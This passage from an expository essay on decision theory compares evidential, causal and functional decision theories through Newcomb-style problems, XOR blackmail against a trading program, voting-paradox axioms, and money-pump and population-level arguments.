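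Kment's theory handles Ahmed's bets well, but it makes the trading agent exploitable again. A computer program may have excellent reason to believe that its code and input determine its response. Under Kment's theory, a trading agent that believes this follows EDT, so it pays the researcher. Suppose the researcher never makes mistakes and the agent gives its two acts the same weights. Paying is better by $50 million under EDT, and refusing is better by $100 million under CDT, so the agent pays if it is more than two thirds sure that its response is predetermined.

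### An election among later selves

*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) compares a decision to an election. The voters are the agent's possible future selves, whose beliefs differ because each has learned something different about what the agent chose. In the e-mail case, the self who has paid thinks there is no scandal and wishes it had kept its $100 million. The self who has refused thinks there is a scandal and is glad it did not also lose $100 million. Both prefer refusing, so an EDT agent that pays goes against a unanimous vote.

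Briggs introduces two conditions that any adequate decision theory should meet and proves that no theory can meet both. Two conditions adapted from voting theory are enough to produce a conflict of this kind:

- **Unanimity:** If every later self prefers one act to another, the agent should rank it higher.
- **No outside votes:** The agent's ranking of two acts should depend only on how the selves who would perform those two acts value them.

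Suppose a perfect predictor has set the payoffs of three acts according to which one it foresaw:

| | Act A | Act B | Act C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Predictor foresaw B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor foresaw C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each row also shows how the later self who performed that act values all three acts. The selves who perform A and B both prefer A to B. If they were the only voters, Unanimity would require the agent to rank A above B. The self who performs C disagrees but has no vote on A and B, so the agent must still rank A above B. The selves who perform B and C both prefer B to C, and the selves who perform C and A both prefer C to A, so by the same reasoning the agent must rank B above C and C above A. These rankings form a cycle, so no transitive ranking satisfies both conditions.

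EDT satisfies the rule against outside votes because it evaluates each act only from the perspective of the self that performs it. But EDT violates Unanimity, as the trading agent's payment shows.

CDT satisfies Unanimity, provided that the agent gives each act some probability. The value it assigns to an act X is an average over the later selves:

U(X) = Σ_A Pr(A) × U(X | A)

Here U(X | A) is the value of X according to the self who has done A. If every self prefers X to Y, X has the higher average. But the average weights each self by how likely the agent is to become that self, and it includes selves who would perform some third act.

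These weights help to explain a well-known objection to CDT that Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Let a world without psychopaths be worth 10 to him, his own death −100, and leaving the button alone 0. Suppose he would have a 95% chance of being a psychopath if he pressed and a 1% chance if he didn't, and that he gives himself a 5% chance of pressing. The self who presses then values pressing at −94.5, and the self who doesn't values it at 8.9. CDT gives the second self 95% of the vote:

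0.05 × (−94.5) + 0.95 × 8.9 = 3.73

It therefore tells Paul to press the button, whereas EDT and benchmark theory tell him to leave it alone.

Benchmark theory can violate both conditions. It did so when the terrible hedge made the agent pay, even though every later self would still have preferred to refuse. The theory still cycled among A, B and C even when dominated acts were excluded.

In a LessWrong thread about Briggs's paper, *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*, one commenter objects that much of the trouble in voting theory comes from looking only at how voters rank the candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem, for example, no longer applies if a voting rule can use the strength of each voter's preferences. Another commenter replies that Briggs's result does not rely on such strengths but still applies to agents that have them.

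Both conditions let the agent take account of how strongly each self prefers one act to another, but the proof with three acts shows that this information doesn't prevent a circle, because the circle follows from the direction of the preferences alone. Adding up all the selves' utilities does give a transitive ranking, in this case a three-way tie at 3, but it does so by counting the preferences of the self who performs C when comparing A and B. Gallow's stable causal theory compares each pair of acts using only the preferences of the two selves who perform them, so its comparisons can form a circle.

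A more basic objection in the thread is that pleasing one's future self is a bad aim, since taking an addictive drug might achieve it. A defender answers that Briggs is concerned with choices that change the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The first critic also complains that the theorem can't distinguish CDT from a perverse theory that always recommends the worst act. This is true, but Briggs offers the conditions only as necessary for an adequate theory, so a good theory and a terrible one can both fail them.

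The main choice for anyone looking for axioms is which condition to give up. Unanimity makes an agent refuse to pay the researcher, but it also makes the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because both later selves would prefer the extra thousand. A two-boxer can therefore keep Unanimity and give up the other condition by letting other selves' preferences count. A one-boxer has to reject Unanimity and can keep the other condition, as EDT does, but it needs a further axiom to stop the payments.

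Briggs thinks such conflicts are uncommon, because most decisions are like elections in which all the voters agree. Where the tickle defence works, all the later selves have the same beliefs about everything the act doesn't affect, so they rank the acts the same way.

### When the agent cannot trust itself to choose well

An agent might rank its options very well and still doubt that it will choose the best one. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part has imperfect information about the decision-making part, so it assigns every option a positive probability. It evaluates options as EDT does, by computing the expected reward given each one.

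Hoang proves that for any number n, there is a problem with n options in which such an agent thinks it has a probability of at least 1 − 1/n of choosing badly. The agent faces n closed boxes and may take one. A predictor with the same data and initial beliefs works out how likely the agent thinks it is to take each box, then puts the reward in the first box whose probability is no more than 1/n. There must be such a box because the probabilities add up to 1.

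For example, the agent might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to taking each of three boxes. The reward is then in the second box, since 0.3 is the first number no greater than 1/3. The belief system can infer this, but it also assigns a 70% chance to the decision system taking another box. If it became confident that the decision system would take the second box, the predictor would put the reward elsewhere.

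EDT and CDT agree about which box to take here, because the predictor responds to what the agent believed before choosing. The problem remains no matter which axioms the agent's ranking satisfies. Hoang concludes that choosing the option one's beliefs rank highest is a property an algorithm may have in some problems but can't be expected to have in all of them, so it cannot itself be a decision algorithm.

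The theorem rules out only an agent that both chooses well in this problem and knows that it will. A decision system that followed the belief system's advice would still get the reward every time, as long as the belief system kept doubting it.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, because its framework assumes that rewards may depend on AIXI's actions but not on the probabilities AIXI assigned to taking them. This is another independence condition, and it would exclude Hoang's predictor. Hoang doubts that a real agent could rely on this condition, since a real agent is part of its environment and something else there could analyse it.

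### How much more the predictor must know

Hoang's other theorem measures how much an EDT agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor knowing more than the agent does. In this version, the predictor has all of the agent's data and more. It calculates the probability ω that the agent will take one box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω.

Let p be the agent's own probability of taking one box, and σ² the variance of ω from the agent's point of view. The variance is high if the agent thinks the extra data could change the prediction a lot, and zero if it thinks they will make no difference. Hoang shows that the probability of a full box is

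p + σ²/p if the agent takes one box

p − σ²/(1 − p) if it takes both

The difference is σ²/(p(1 − p)). If r is the amount in the transparent box and R the amount that may be in the opaque one, EDT therefore favours one box exactly when

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

For example, suppose the agent is undecided, with p = 0.5, and thinks that the predictor's extra data will have moved ω to either 0.9 or 0.1. The variance is 0.16, and the box has an 82% chance of being full if the agent takes one box and an 18% chance if it takes both. With the usual amounts of money, the predictor needs far less information, and predictions of 0.516 or 0.484 would be enough.

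If the transparent box holds $100 million and the opaque one holds $150 million, as in the researcher's e-mail, the right-hand side must be at least two thirds. An undecided agent would then need to expect predictions of at least 0.908 or at most 0.092.

If the predictor has no information that the agent lacks, σ² is zero and even an EDT agent takes both boxes. The tickle defence needs this condition, and Hoang's formula shows how quickly the defence weakens as the predictor gains an information advantage. Hoang suggests that social media algorithms may already have such an advantage, predicting many of their users' future decisions better than the users can.

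### What the proofs leave possible

None of these three papers proves anything about XOR blackmail. Elga's contradiction requires a bet on the laws of nature as well as one on the past, and the trading agent faces neither bet. The two-box version could therefore still have an answer that covers both scandals and boxes of money, but that answer can't rely on a clause that holds fixed everything beyond the agent's influence.

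The one-box version is even less affected. Its supporters reject Two-box and Unanimity from the start, because both would cost them the million. Hoang's theorem about badly chosen boxes applies to them as much as to everyone else, but it concerns whether an agent can trust itself to follow its ranking. No axioms about the ranking would solve that problem.

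## Whether losing money to a predictor counts against an axiom

An EDT agent pays the researcher, and a CDT agent buys a box that is probably empty. Defenders of each theory treat the other agent's loss as evidence of a mistake. But a loss is no reason to give up an axiom if it results from bad luck, or from somebody's decision to reward a different kind of person.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In 1981 David Lewis reported that one-boxers had begun to taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They argue that CDT tells people to choose an option that foreseeably does worse, because people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer on average than people who take one.

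Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that one version of this argument begs the question. It assumes that a rational agent picks the act with the highest average payoff among those who perform it, which restates EDT. A better version argues that one-boxers are richer because they choose rationally, and that this is the best explanation of their wealth.

Causalists accept that one-boxers end up richer but explain it differently. Wells imagines an observer who looks at each person and puts a million dollars in the opaque box if he judges that the person has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people usually take one box and everyone else usually takes both. One-boxers then usually get rich because they have blue eyes. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes in this case, because people know their own eye colour and learn nothing about it from their choice. In Newcomb's problem,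 the predictor may similarly be rewarding some feature of the brain that one-boxers tend to have. If so, most two-boxers face an opaque box that would have been empty whatever they chose, so they never had the opportunity to win a million.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that they did. He begins with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the free will debate. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Unknown to him, Black has put a chip in his brain to detect a pattern without which Jones never decides to vote for McCain. If the chip had detected the pattern, Black would have made Jones vote for Obama. Many philosophers conclude that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

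Ahmed then turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must come before pressing M, Black adds $1 million whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Nothing stopped him from pressing M. If Black's control removes opportunities, Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get it.

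A causalist can reply that an opportunity depends on what would have happened if Jones had acted differently and the past had been the same. The chip had detected nothing, so pressing M would have earned him nothing. Ahmed agrees that this reply blocks the argument, but the reply also implies that the first Jones could have voted for McCain, since the chip had detected nothing in that case either. A causalist can probably accept that implication. The dispute about opportunities therefore depends on whether we should hold the past fixed, which the two sides already disagreed about.

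### A fair game that the evidentialist loses

Wells's own example removes the favouritism. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor forecasts this choice and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to buy. In the other two cases, a second coin decides. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

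With a perfect predictor, the values under EDT are:

| | Before looking | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the cheque if she buys | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance of the cheque if she takes it free | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Value of buying | −$2,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Value of taking it free | $1,000 | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Eva follows EDT. She knows that if she looks, she will buy the box whatever the light shows, because buying will then seem better by about $333. Before looking, she thinks buying is a terrible idea. So she pays $2,000 not to look and takes the box for free, which leaves her with $4,000 or −$6,000, an average loss of $1,000. Casey follows CDT. She looks, takes the box for free and gets $6,000 or −$4,000, an average gain of $1,000.

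Casey is $2,000 better off however the coin lands, and nobody filled the box with either of them in mind. Much like the researcher's e-mail, the light turns a pointless payment into good news. The example needs a predictor that is at least about 97% accurate, because with a less accurate one Eva would no longer buy after seeing the light.

Eva would do as well as Casey if she could commit herself to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that Casey can't commit herself either, so this inability doesn't explain why only Eva loses.

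Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described any one decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. Ahmed finds four problems that Wells's example could represent, and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but do worse. Weatherson, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), takes Ahmed's complaint to be that Eva and Casey are not in the same situation because they have different evidence when they decide whether to look: Eva expects to follow EDT later, and Casey expects to follow CDT.

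Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent expects an empty box and the EDT agent expects a full one. If that difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use Newcomb's problem to argue that they end up richer. This seems right, so Ahmed's reply may protect EDT from Wells, but only by giving up what Ahmed calls probably the most popular argument for one-boxing.

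Weatherson adds a game in which the difference in evidence plays no part. The player sees how a fair coin has landed and plays Up or Down. A demon has reliably predicted her plan for both results. It sees her move but not the coin, and tries to guess how the coin landed. If her move tells it nothing, it guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and move | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
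|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everybody plays Up after heads. After tails, an EDT agent plays Down and gets 44, because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails. Playing Up would mean that the demon was guessing at random, for an average of 34. Over many games she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. An agent that follows Gallow's stable causal theory also plays Up after tails. Her moves never reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 127.

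Most of that comes from the payoff of 400. If that payoff were less than 60, the EDT agent would do better, but neither agent would reason differently after tails, the only case where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that such comparisons show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and that neither EDT nor Gallow's theory recommends choosing on that basis. He leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can use the argument. An agent that compared whole policies before the coin toss would play Up every time.

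### What the exploiter may know

Dutch book and money pump arguments have stricter conditions. Rabinowicz (2014) says in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that the exploiter must not know more than the agent, because even a fully rational agent can lose to somebody better informed. Gustafsson (2022) adds in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the agent must know in advance what decisions it will face, and must then pay for something it could have kept for free.

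Fallenstein's researcher breaks the first rule by finding out whether there is a scandal. With that knowledge he could take money from anybody. The trading agent puts the odds against a scandal at 249 to 1, so a researcher who had found one could bet $1 million on it at those odds and win $249 million. The seller in the Adversarial Offer also has an advantage, because she knows which boxes she filled.

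Oesterheld and Conitzer remove the seller's advantage by having an outside predictor fill the boxes. She never looks inside, so she knows exactly as much as the buyer, and he still buys. The e-mail scheme allows the same change. A third party could investigate the scandal, predict the agent and send the request, while the person who collects the money knows only that the request has gone out.

The payment to the researcher is still not the sure loss that a Dutch book requires, because an agent with a scandal never makes it. But the spam filter can produce a sure loss if a salesman offers it to the EDT agent for $1 million before anybody has investigated the scandal. The agent knows that it would pay the researcher if asked, so it buys the filter. Whether or not there is a scandal, it ends up $1 million worse off than if it had declined the filter and refused the researcher. The salesman needs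 no secret information. Wells's $2,000 fee works the same way, as do the 20 cents that a CDT agent pays on Monday to avoid buying a box on Tuesday, so each theory leads to a sure loss even by the strict rules.

Rabinowicz argues that a logically competent agent that prefers to be better off can fall for a Dutch book or a money pump only if it decides on each offer separately. Looking ahead does not always protect such an agent, because the exploiter can keep repeating an offer that the agent has turned down. But an agent that decided on all the offers together would notice that refusing every one leaves it better off. In his view, these arguments show only that an agent should satisfy the axioms if it decides one thing at a time.

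Here the filter counts against combining EDT with piecemeal choice, because an EDT agent that decided about the filter and the e-mail together would decline both. Deciding jointly also makes a CDT agent decline Monday's offer, but it does not help with the Adversarial Offer alone, which involves only one decision.

Causalists have another way to dismiss a sure loss. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a game for twins. Each twin has a box, and a fair coin toss determines whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. A twin who opens a full box keeps the money. If the boxes are empty, each twin pays $40 for every box that either of them opens. Each twin can also buy a bet for $65 that pays $140 if the boxes are empty.

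A CDT agent buys the bet and opens her box, since opening gains her $10 on average whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, and each loses exactly $5 however the coin lands. Two EDT agents buy the bet, leave their boxes closed and gain $5 each on average. No one in the game knows more than the players. Schwarz replies that CDT agents lose because the game pairs them with other CDT agents. If her twin opens her box, an agent who leaves her own closed loses $15 on average, so opening is still her better option.

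Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to dismiss arguments based on losing money only when they become inconvenient, since Dutch books are among the main reasons for maximising expected utility. They accept that no theory can earn the most in every situation, because somebody could always reward people just for using a different one. They propose to look instead for cases where an agent gives money away although it could have left with no loss. A two-boxer passes this test because he leaves with at least $1,000, while the buyer of a box fails it. The trading agent is harder to judge, because it thinks that if it refused, it would turn out to have lost $150 million already.

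The rule about knowledge doesn't fit computer programs well. If a program's code is public, the program can read it too, so in one sense the exploiter has no advantage. But the exploiter can run the program to the end before making its own decision, which the program itself can't always do. Rabinowicz's arguments assume an agent that is good at logic and mathematics, which should perhaps be able to work out its own output. But a CDT buyer that predicted it would buy a particular box would know that box was empty and change its mind, making the prediction wrong.

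The rule also has a narrower purpose than Dewey's. It helps us judge whether a loss reveals irrationality. Someone who trusts a program with money wants to avoid the loss whether or not it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent that gives money away also gives others an incentive to set up the situation in which it does so.

### When to start counting

Suppose we compare the losses of everybody who received the researcher's e-mail. If the researcher never makes mistakes, those who paid lost $50 million less than those who refused, so "Why ain'cha rich?" is an argument for paying. But if we include the people who never received an e-mail, those who would refuse are far better off on average than those who would pay.

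Wells discusses a betting example from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. You must bet on each game, either risking $2 on the Yankees to win $1 or risking $1 on the Red Sox to win $2. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win. Under EDT you always bet on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. You then lose 70 cents per game on average, while somebody who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents. Yet Red Sox backers do better than Yankees backers who heard the same prediction, winning $2 instead of $1 if told they will win and losing $1 instead of $2 if told they will lose.

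A causalist will object to both ways of counting, because they compare people whose circumstances differ. She would compare only people in the same state, such as those with a full box or those with a scandal. With perfect predictors, the three counts give these results:

| People compared | Newcomb's problem | The e-mail | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the same state | two boxes, by $1,000 | refusing, by $100 million | CDT |
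| Those who face the choice, grouped by what they do | one box, by $999,000 | paying, by $50 million | EDT |
| The whole population, grouped by what they would do | one box, by $999,000 | refusing, by $99.6 million | FDT and policy choice |

(With a perfect predictor, the first row has to compare each person with what they would have got by acting differently.)

The last two rows match for Newcomb's problem, where everyone faces the choice, but differ for the e-mail, because the researcher selects who receives it. Anyone who wants an agent to get the million in Newcomb's problem and refuse in the e-mail case therefore needs the third count, and has to explain why an agent already reading the e-mail should care about people who never got one. A loss is evidence against an axiom only if the axiom's defenders accept the way of counting that shows the loss.

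### A measure for whole populations

Sjölander proposes an explicit version of the third count. He imagines a policy-maker who can make everybody follow a decision theory d, perhaps through education. He scores the theory by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result.

He also proposes personal decision theory, a new theory under which each agent chooses the act that it expects to be best for itself. He defines EDT and CDT, by contrast, in terms of averages over a population. For example, suppose 70% of people would be happy only if they smoked and 30% only if they did not, and give happiness a utility of 1. CDT agents who know these averages all smoke, so their average utility is 0.7. Followers of personal decision theory each do what suits them, so their average utility is 1.

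Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, and that CDT scores at least as high as EDT, under two assumptions:

1. Agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise.
2. The theory an agent follows affects its utility only through the act it chooses.

Personal decision theory's first assumption is very strong, since it requires each agent to know exactly how well off it would be after every act. It is hardly surprising that nobody can beat an agent with that knowledge. Sjölander himself suspects that some writers already took CDT to be about the agent's own case. If so, the new theory is close to CDT with perfect information.

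The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let x be the amount in the transparent box and z the amount that may be in the opaque one. Let Δ be how much likelier the predictor is to forecast two boxes if everybody follows CDT than if everybody follows EDT. Then

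E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ

so CDT scores higher exactly when Δ < x/z. With the usual amounts, x/z is 0.001. A predictor that relies only on age, sex and education would not notice that the policy-maker had changed how people decide. Δ would be zero, and CDT would win by $1,000. If the agent's theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT wins by $999,000. Neal recommends two boxes against any predictor that we could build today, but on Sjölander's measure this is right only if the predictor is almost completely insensitive to how people decide.

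Sjölander does not calculate scores for the e-mail case or the Adversarial Offer, but the measure is easy to extend to them. CDT scores higher than EDT in the e-mail case, because its followers refuse to pay, and EDT scores higher in the Adversarial Offer, because its followers buy nothing. FDT matches the higher score in both cases, and also in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by modelling how the agent decides. The measure also does not reward giving up smoking in the lesion problem, because a policy-maker who changes how people decide does not change who has the lesion.

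These scores are about which theory to spread, which is a different decision from which boxes to take. Teaching people to take one box can cause a predictor to put a million dollars in their boxes, so a causal decision theorist has good reason to support teaching this, even if she takes both boxes herself once the predictor has gone.
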